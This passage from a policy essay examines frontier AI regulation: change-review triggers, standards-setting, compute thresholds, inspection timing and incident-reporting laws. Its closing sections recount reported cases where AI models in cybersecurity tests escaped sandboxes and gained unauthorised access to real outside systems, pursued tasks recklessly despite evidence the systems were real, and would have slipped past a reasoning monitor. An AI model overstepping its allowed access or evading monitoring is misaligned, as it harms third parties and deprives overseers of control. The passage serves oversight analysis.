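For frontier models, the closest thing in force is the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired. Developers that sign it must send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report when they have reason to think something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples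 include new tools, further training, a serious incident with a similar model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. The Code therefore covers both changes to a product and new knowledge about an unchanged one, which aviation handles separately.

If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before putting the change on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The developer normally sends the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. If the office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 business days, provided it sends a shorter interim report at once. Unlike the British offshore regulator, the AI Office does not have to accept the new argument before the change goes ahead.

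### One model and five changes

Suppose that a developer sells a frontier model as a general assistant and also in a version that ranks job applicants. Examiners have approved both. Over the next six months the developer makes five changes:

- It gives the model a web browser.
- It relaxes a filter on questions about breaking into computers, because the filter was turning away legitimate security engineers.
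- It adds an instruction to finish tasks without asking the user to confirm each step.
- It trains the model further on newer material of the same kind.
- It puts the model to work in its own research, writing and running code for experiments on the model's successor.

The developer also has an authorised change plan, which covers only the retraining and sets pass marks for accuracy and for dangerous abilities. Aircraft and medical device rules do not legally apply to such a model, so the first two columns below use the tests from those rules by analogy. The EU column covers the recruiting version because the general assistant has no conformity assessment to reopen.

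| Change | Type certificate | FDA change plan | EU substantial modification | Live certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Reopens: a major change | Reopens: outside the plan | Probably reopens if the model can now look up applicants | Reopens |
| Relaxed filter | Reopens: weakens a safety feature | Reopens: outside the plan | Probably not, because the filter has little to do with ranking applicants | Reopens: the filter is part of the safety configuration |
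| New instruction | Reopens: changes how the system operates | Reopens if it could significantly affect safety | Probably reopens, because it weakens human oversight | Reopens if the certificate covers the instructions |
| Further training | Reopens unless the developer can show no appreciable effect | Does not reopen if the new version passes | Does not reopen if the developer planned for it in the first assessment | Reopens: a new model version |
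| Research role | Does not reopen: the design is the same | Does not reopen: the product on sale is the same | Does not reopen: the recruiting purpose is the same | Reopens if the certificate covers the whole company |

The designs differ most over the retraining and least over the browser. The FDA's approach allows the retrained model because it relies on the pass marks, which is reasonable for software with one job. A test set of scans can show fairly well whether a tumour detector has become worse. A frontier model has too many abilities for anyone to write a pass mark for each, so a plan that covers retraining may authorise changes that nobody thought to measure. Live certification avoids this by reviewing every new version, but it requires many more reviews.

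The filter exposes a different gap in the EU test, which follows the purpose of the high-risk system. A recruiting tool's ability to explain hacking has little bearing on whether it ranks applicants fairly. The danger is mainly in the general assistant, where the Code would apply instead. A signatory that relied on the filter in its risk assessment would have to revise the assessment before relaxing the filter for customers.

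Product rules barely cover the research role, because nobody outside the company receives anything new. Live certification would cover it if the auditors examined the whole company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Under the Code, a material change in a model's use is also a reason to update the report, which must describe how the developer uses the model to build or test others. But the developer has to finish the update beforehand only for changes that reach the market, so it could start the research and complete the update later.

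### Where to set the trigger

Strict triggers can delay urgent repairs. A developer might learn that people are sharing a prompt that gets past its filter, and have a fix ready within an hour. If every change to a filter reopened the approval, the model would stay vulnerable until the review ended. Developers might also put off improvements or combine them into one large release that is harder to examine. CERRE, whose paper had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, warns that too broad a reading of "substantial modification" would discourage providers from improving their systems. Those companies would benefit from a narrower reading, but the point holds for safety improvements too.

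A regime can answer most of this by letting developers install urgent repairs, or withdraw a bad update, immediately and submit the evidence within days. The review can also reuse earlier test results. The European Commission's general guide to product rules already says that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. But a repair can also cause harm. Training a model to refuse more hacking questions, for example, may change its answers on other subjects, so a fast route needs a firm deadline for the later tests.

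Vague triggers cause the opposite problem. Words such as "material", "significant" and "appreciable" leave room for judgement, and the company that would lose money from a delay usually judges first. Under the EU Act, a provider can also describe its plans so broadly in the first assessment that almost any later change counts as foreseen. CERRE suggests that the AI Office publish criteria, examples of changes that do and do not count, and numerical limits where feasible. Precise limits are easier to enforce, but they go out of date, and developers can design updates to stay just below them. A regulator could reduce that temptation by requiring developers to log every change and give their reasons for judging any change immaterial. An auditor could then check a sample of the small changes.

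Examiners who judge each update separately can miss the combined effect, even if they judge honestly. Suppose a rule reopens an approval when an update raises a model's failure rate on some safety test by more than 10% over the previous version, and each monthly update raises it by 5%. No update triggers a review, but after a year the failure rate is about 80% higher (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8). If the rule instead compares each version with the one the examiners approved, the second update triggers a review, because 1.05² = 1.1025.

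American medical device law contains a version of this safeguard. When a manufacturer seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with an older device that has a change plan, it must use that device as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a series of authorised updates could gradually weaken the standard for later products. The manufacturer can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

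Regular reviews are another safeguard. CERRE proposes that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, while weighing the added burden. The Code already requires developers to provide an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Fixed deadlines can take safety engineers away from more urgent work to write documents nobody needs. The Code partly addresses this by waiving the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

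Comparing each product with its own approved version can still miss problems that arise when products are combined. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that links several AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm afterwards. The first company retrains its system within an authorised plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse. Someone would have to test the linked systems together to find out, and the AI Act does not make clear whose job that is.

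## Who writes safety standards and how they are revised

A change plan or a live certificate needs a written pass mark. In Europe, the job of writing pass marks for high-risk AI went to private standards committees. They missed two deadlines, and legislators then postponed the legal duties. Developers of frontier models still write most of the pass marks for their own products.

### Management, performance and measurement

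A *management-system standard* describes how an organisation should run its work. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess risks, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

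A *performance standard* sets a limit that a product must meet, such as the amount of nitrogen oxides a car may emit per kilometre. Frontier AI has very few such standards. Such a standard might require that when skilled testers try 1,000 times to get past a model's safeguards, no more than one attempt produces usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen.

A *measurement standard* describes how to run a test, so that two laboratories testing the same model get similar results. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance of this kind for automated benchmark tests of language models. For the pathogen limit, a measurement standard would have to specify the testers' training, the time they get, the tools the model can use and who grades the answers. If it didn't specify the time, for example, a developer could meet the limit by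 giving each tester only ten minutes.

A company can satisfy a management-system standard and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a certified developer finds that its new model gives novices real help with a pathogen. The risk team records the finding and sends it to the committee named in the company's procedures. The committee decides the benefits outweigh the risk, writes down its reasons and approves the release. The company has followed its procedures and can still satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, which requires it to have criteria for acceptable risk but lets it choose them.

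Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had gained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the European Commission was questioning the company about recent safety incidents. The certificate covers only how the company manages its work, so the Commission's questions do not show that the certifier made a mistake.

The European Commission has ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 is unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found basic differences in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, so a late product launch can count as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar split between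 ISO's general risk standards and its safety standards.

### How a committee makes a standard

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States, with one vote per country. The national bodies nominate the experts who do the drafting, many of whom work for technology companies or consultancies. A standard normally goes through six stages:

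1. A national body or another eligible group proposes the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must supply experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies comment on the draft until the committee reaches consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point.
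4. All of ISO's and IEC's national members then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the text has changed technically, the members hold a final eight-week vote under the same rules.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

ISO's usual timetables run from 18 to 36 months. A committee can start a revision before the five-year review, but the new text has to go through most of the same votes.

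CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission requests standards to support a particular law. Experts then draft each standard, the public can comment through the national standards bodies, and those bodies hold a formal vote. A standard passes only if at least 55% of the bodies voting support it and the supporters' countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, and the Commission reviews the finished text.

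The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management systems. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The draft of EN 18286 went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's legal effect from 14 October 2026, about 41 months after the request.

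### Presumption of conformity

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of EU law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. Companies do not have to use the standard, but those that don't must prove compliance in some other way.

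Before publishing the reference, the Commission checks the standard against criteria such as whether its requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference if the standard falls short, and member states or the European Parliament can object after publication.

The presumption covers only the standard's subject. EN 18286 sets requirements for the organisation, so a company that meets it gains no presumption that its system is accurate or robust. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. Standards on accuracy and robustness were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The only AI standard that gives a presumption so far is therefore a management-system standard.

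### How late standards helped to delay the law

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, to give companies more than a year to prepare. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. JTC 21 missed the April deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

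Legislators then moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, says compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards, the national authorities and the assessment arrangements were all late. So the committees were only partly responsible. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first duties would have applied.

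The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as final limits. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates prevent a private committee from controlling when a law begins, but companies may again face the duties without the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only bought time, because the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive. If so, finishing the standards would solve only part of the problem.

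If standards are missing or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called *common specifications*. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so for high-risk AI, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. In October it proposed clearer deadlines for standards and clearer rules on when it may write common specifications. It aims to cut the average time for making a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years would still be longer than EN 18286 took.

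### Who can afford to take part

Sending people to years of meetings is a small expense for a company that already employs specialists and has a product at stake, but a much larger one for a charity. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. Such dominance would be one way for companies to capture the standards process.

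The Commission replied that, in a survey of JTC 21's experts, more than half were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. Outsiders can't easily check either account, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission has no official figures.

Counting experts is also a poor way to measure influence. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and a small-business organisation leads the group responsible for EN 18286. The environmental group ECOS follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions. EU funding, which averages about €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €833,000 for ECOS, helps but has to cover standards for all kinds of products.

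The Commission argues that the committees need people who know how AI companies work, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but a weaker reason for secrecy, because publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody. Yet under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who pass on what they heard in a meeting generally may not reveal who else was there or whom they represent.

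### Private committees and public law

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and nobody elects the people who draft their standards. The European Commission (2025) said in a letter of 8 January that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". But the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required the release of four such standards. The Commission now accepts that it must monitor the process in detail, although it says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

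The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Public authorities thus have some control at the beginning and end of the process but less over the choices experts make in between, and drafts and minutes are mostly confidential.

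A committee of engineers is well placed to decide how to measure a model's failure rate, but a legislature or an accountable agency has a better claim to decide how many failures the public should accept, because that is a political question.

### Faster ways to write the rules

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025, and the Commission and member states then endorsed it. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that signing it does not bring a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the Code has no formal alternative. The Code names the severe risks that every signatory must consider, but each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for accepting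 them.

In the United States, NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which includes questions such as why an organisation is building a system and whom it could affect. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on tests for frontier models and has evaluated some under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST is a good candidate for writing measurement standards because it has long experience of them and doesn't sell AI models. But its priorities can change with the government. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed CAISI, previously the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it a stronger focus on national security and American competitiveness.

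Industry bodies can move quickly too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it publishes technical guidance that is easy to update. Its member companies fund it, so it is unlikely to set a limit that would keep one of their products off the market.

| Text | Who settles it | Time needed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies | Usually 18–36 months | None unless a law or contract adopts it |
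| Harmonised European standard | National standards bodies, then the Commission | About 41 months for EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, then the Commission and member states | About 10 months | Signatories can use it to show compliance |
| NIST guidance | A federal agency, after public comment | About 18 months for the 2023 framework | None unless a law or contract adopts it |
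| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Member companies | No fixed timetable | None |
| Developer's safety framework | The developer | Days, if its managers agree | Large developers must follow their own under California's law now, and later under New York's and Illinois's |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. A developer can comply by describing a modest effort. Of the texts in the table, SB 53 requires developers to follow only their own frameworks.

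### California's proposed baseline

On 18 November 2026 California released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study.

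The baseline needs legislation, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January. Newsom also urged Congress to adopt the state's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum.

SB 53 left the details to developers because they have much of the technical expertise, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify*. A state agency would have to hire or borrow that expertise to write the standards itself, but the public would get a minimum standard that a developer could not lower by editing its own framework.

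The effect would depend on which kind of standard the state wrote. A management-system baseline would add little for the largest developers, which already have to publish and follow a framework. A performance limit would change more, but the state would first need a reliable test. If the baseline applied to every AI company, a long list of required procedures could also burden a small company whose software only sorts invoices, though a limit on help with biological weapons makes sense for anyone whose model could provide it.

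### Duties in the statute, tests elsewhere

A *layered* design puts the parts of a rule that should last in a statute and the parts that will go out of date in documents that are easier to change. The statute might forbid the release of a model that gives novices substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, unless safeguards prevent that help. An agency rule would define "substantial", perhaps as a certain increase in novices' success rate, and the agency would review the figure each year. Technical guidance would describe the test and could change within weeks if attackers found a new way past the safeguards.

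The EU has used a version of this design for products since 1985, with essential requirements in legislation and technical details in harmonised standards. The postponement showed that the requirements may be hard to apply while the standards are missing. A statute can reduce this problem by stating what happens if a standard is late. For example, the duty could start on time, and each developer would have to justify its own test to the agency until an official one was ready.

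Someone could also weaken the law quietly through the lower layers. An agency head who disliked the duty could define "substantial" so narrowly that no model ever qualified. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and consult independent scientists would make this harder to hide. A statute could also let the agency tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after a longer review, although this would slow the removal of requirements that proved useless.

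A more basic worry is that standards written too early will preserve poor methods. Ziosi and colleagues find that the science of frontier AI safety lacks a stable consensus and that existing AI risk standards mostly address systems built for narrow tasks. In 2023, a committee might reasonably have chosen a multiple-choice biology exam as the test for dangerous knowledge. Such an exam would reveal little about a later model that can plan experiments and operate laboratory software. If the exam had become a harmonised standard, a developer whose model passed it could still have relied on the presumption of conformity.

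This is a strong objection to fixing a particular test or limit for years. It applies much less to duties to keep records, report incidents or admit examiners, which do not depend on which testing method is best. Waiting for a consensus also leaves each developer to choose its own tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare the results.

Expiry dates on official tests would help. A test could lapse after a year unless the agency renewed it. If the agency was late, the previous version could stay in use for a short, fixed period. A developer could use a newer method sooner if the developer showed that it worked at least as well as the official test, for example by trying both on models with deliberately planted flaws.

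### Computing power as a threshold

The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations show how hard it is to choose what belongs in a statute. For most language models, engineers can estimate the computing used in training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to learn from. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold but below the American one.

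A developer can calculate how much computing power training will use before it starts, when there is no model to test, so computing power is a convenient way to decide who must undergo closer examination. It is a poor measure of danger, though, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 in three years (2^(36/8) ≈ 23). An ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴, below even the EU threshold. The estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months, so the three-year factor could be anywhere from about 6 to 150. A legislature therefore can't write a reliable schedule of future thresholds into the statute.

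The threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it with models that are well behind the frontier. Lowering the threshold to cover small but capable models would bring in even more of these developers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request, recommended that governments be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as update its number. The EU Act partly allows this. The Commission can add other indicators to the threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on grounds such as its abilities or number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. These options are more accurate than a fixed number, but they require officials who can assess a model and defend their decision.

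Even a computing threshold needs a measurement standard, because two honest engineers could reach different totals for the same model, depending on whether they counted the computing that another model used to write some of its training text. Developers also do the counting themselves. The November 2026 open letter on the EU's frontier rules, which Uuk summarises, called for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing use and test results. Without that capacity, a developer just above the threshold has an incentive to undercount, and the AI Office would have to rely largely on the developer's own records to detect it.

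## Incident reports, monitoring and the timing of checks

A regulator that relies on developers' records also needs a way to learn of problems that nobody has recorded, or that appear in records nobody has read. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, named two. In *police-patrol* oversight, the overseer regularly inspects a sample of an agency's work. In *fire-alarm* oversight, the overseer sets up rules and channels that let other people complain or report, and then responds. Scholars who saw few patrols had concluded that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, because other people then did most of the watching.

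Illinois's yearly audits will be patrols. Incident reports, user complaints and whistleblowers are alarms.

Routine inspections miss what happens between visits, what falls outside the sample and what inspectors don't know how to recognise. They also cost money even when nothing is wrong. Incident reporting depends on someone who notices the harm, can trace it to an AI system and has a reason to report it. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system may never learn that one was used. The developer is usually best placed to notice a problem but often has the most to lose by reporting it.

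Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, later asked when a legislature can learn from such arrangements. In their model, an alarm informs the overseer only if the overseer has some reason to believe the person who raises it, such as shared interests or a penalty for lying. Similarly, a year without incident reports is reassuring only if developers would have lost something by failing to report an incident.

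### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose that checks come at regular intervals of length *T*, and each has a chance *p* of finding a given fault. A fault that appears at a random moment waits *T*/2 on average for the next check. On average it takes 1/*p* checks to find the fault, so after the first check there are 1/*p* − 1 further waits of length *T*:

average time hidden = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

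A yearly check that finds half of all faults leaves a fault hidden for 18 months on average. A quarterly check of the same quality cuts this to 4.5 months. A weekly check that finds only one fault in twenty also takes about 4.5 months (19.5 weeks), despite being 13 times as frequent as the quarterly one. When the chance that a check finds a fault (*p*) is small, the average delay is close to the interval between checks (*T*) divided by *p*, so an inspectorate that checks ten times as often but is a tenth as likely to find a fault each time gains almost nothing. Raising the yearly check's detection rate to 90% would reduce the delay from 18 months to about seven.

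Some faults last much longer than the average. With yearly checks and *p* = 0.5, one fault in eight survives three checks and stays hidden for more than three years.

The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding a fault. Real checks often miss the same faults, and repeating a test that cannot detect a certain fault will not reveal it. Inspectors can reduce this problem by changing their methods between visits or bringing in a different team.

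Some harmful events are over before any inspector arrives. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. An inspector who comes three months after an agent's ten-hour task can examine only the logs, so requiring complete logs may matter as much as how often inspectors visit.

California and New York both expect large developers to send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's reporting page, while in New York the new office has to agree to any other schedule. Because the developer makes the assessments itself, the value of even frequent summaries depends on how thoroughly its staff look for risks.

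### What developers must report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*, following a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Both articles will matter mainly once the postponed high-risk rules begin.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty is flawed because the Act defines a serious incident only for an AI system, and treats a model as one component of a system. The Code of Practice fills this gap for its signatories with a list of harms and deadlines. It also commits them to monitor their models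 after release, using sources such as user feedback and rewards for people who find flaws.

California's SB 53 requires reports of a *critical safety incident*. The statute, in CounselStack's copy, recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materialises and causes harm.
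- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

| Rule | What requires a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
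| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, with the same four kinds | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that one occurred |
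| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident, closely following the other two states | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Illinois Senate Democrats' summary, which is the source for the Illinois recipients and deadlines, says members of the public will also be able to report incidents. New York requires every frontier developer to report, but the State Senate's text provides civil penalties only for large developers that fail to do so.

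The first report can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and a statement of whether it involved internal use of a model. California and New York let the developer send an amended report later but do not require one. The Code, by contrast, requires an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

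Most of this information will stay out of public view. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due a year later. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of one unusual incident could identify the developer involved, so officials may disclose little. The EU Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

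### Where a model goes, what people do with it and what happens next

Incident reports cover single events, so a regulator that wants to see trends needs three kinds of monitoring data. *Integration data* describe which companies have built a model into their products, with which tools and for how many users. *Use data* describe what people ask the model to do and how it responds. *Harm data* describe the consequences, such as fraud losses, injuries and complaints.

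Different organisations hold these data. A hospital that treats a poisoned patient may not know that a chatbot recommended the dose. The developer may have the conversation but not know that the user fell ill. Somebody would have to join the two records to discover the problem, and the joined record would reveal a person's illness and their private conversation. Integration data are less personal, but they can expose a company's customers and plans.

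A developer could share only totals. That works for common harms, but the rarest events are often the most important, and a total of three may be enough to identify the people involved. Alternatively, the regulator could send a question, such as how many accounts asked for help with a particular toxin, and the developer could search its own files and return the number. The conversations then stay with the developer, but the regulator has to trust the search unless an auditor can repeat it on a sample.

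For now, developers largely choose what to share about misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The company also passed intelligence to authorities where it thought this appropriate. Such case studies help other developers recognise the same methods, but they include only misuse that Anthropic caught.

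### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 are a good test of these arrangements because the company gave dates. During cybersecurity tests in environments built by another company, Irregular, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left internet access open.

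Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that had set off no alarm. The company started looking only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had broken out of a test and reached another company's systems. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest dating from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing, although in the most serious case a model had gained access to several hundred rows of real data.

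The review was a patrol-style check, and it missed an incident. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, staff found runs that the first search had overlooked. These included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Repeating the first search every week would not have caught the January incident if it kept leaving out the same runs.

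Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident found outside the company. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The company's explanation changed as well. In July it described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. In September, after closer analysis, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also found that a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning would have led it to conclude that everything was simulated.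 A regulator that received only the first report would have had the wrong explanation, which is a good argument for the Code's compulsory follow-up.

### Would the law have required a report?

SB 53 was in force, but it almost certainly did not require an incident report. Nobody died or suffered a reported injury, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from California's emergency office said at an August hearing that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. The site added that the law did not cover Anthropic's incidents either.

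KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the gap to an exclusion for safety evaluations. Under SB 53, that exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it. The law's requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm matters more. Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that requires no actual harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, but it had only weak technical evidence on whether Mythos 5's stated reasons matched its internal processing. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether a model was deceptive.

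New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and their definitions are so close to California's that the result under them would almost certainly have been the same. Article 73 would not have applied because the models were not high-risk systems under the Act.

The EU Code is the most likely to have required a report. Anthropic has signed the Code, whose category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. If these incidents were serious enough, the five-day deadline expired on 29 July, the day before Anthropic's public post. The company could argue that the incidents were not "serious", or that the duty does not extend to a research model it had not put on the European market. The post does not mention telling any regulator, although the company may have done so privately.

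Earlier American drafts were broader. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, SB 1047, covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar definition before the legislature replaced it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. That is plausible, but a developer could have disputed whether an escape during a test demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Amendments also narrowed SB 53 before it passed, limiting certain categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

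Shorter deadlines would have changed very little. The deadlines all start when the developer discovers or suspects an incident, and Anthropic published its account six days after finding the first three. New York's limit is 12 days shorter than California's, but the January incident went unnoticed for seven months. To get earlier reports, a law would need to define the events more broadly and require developers to search their records for them.

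### What aviation learned from near misses

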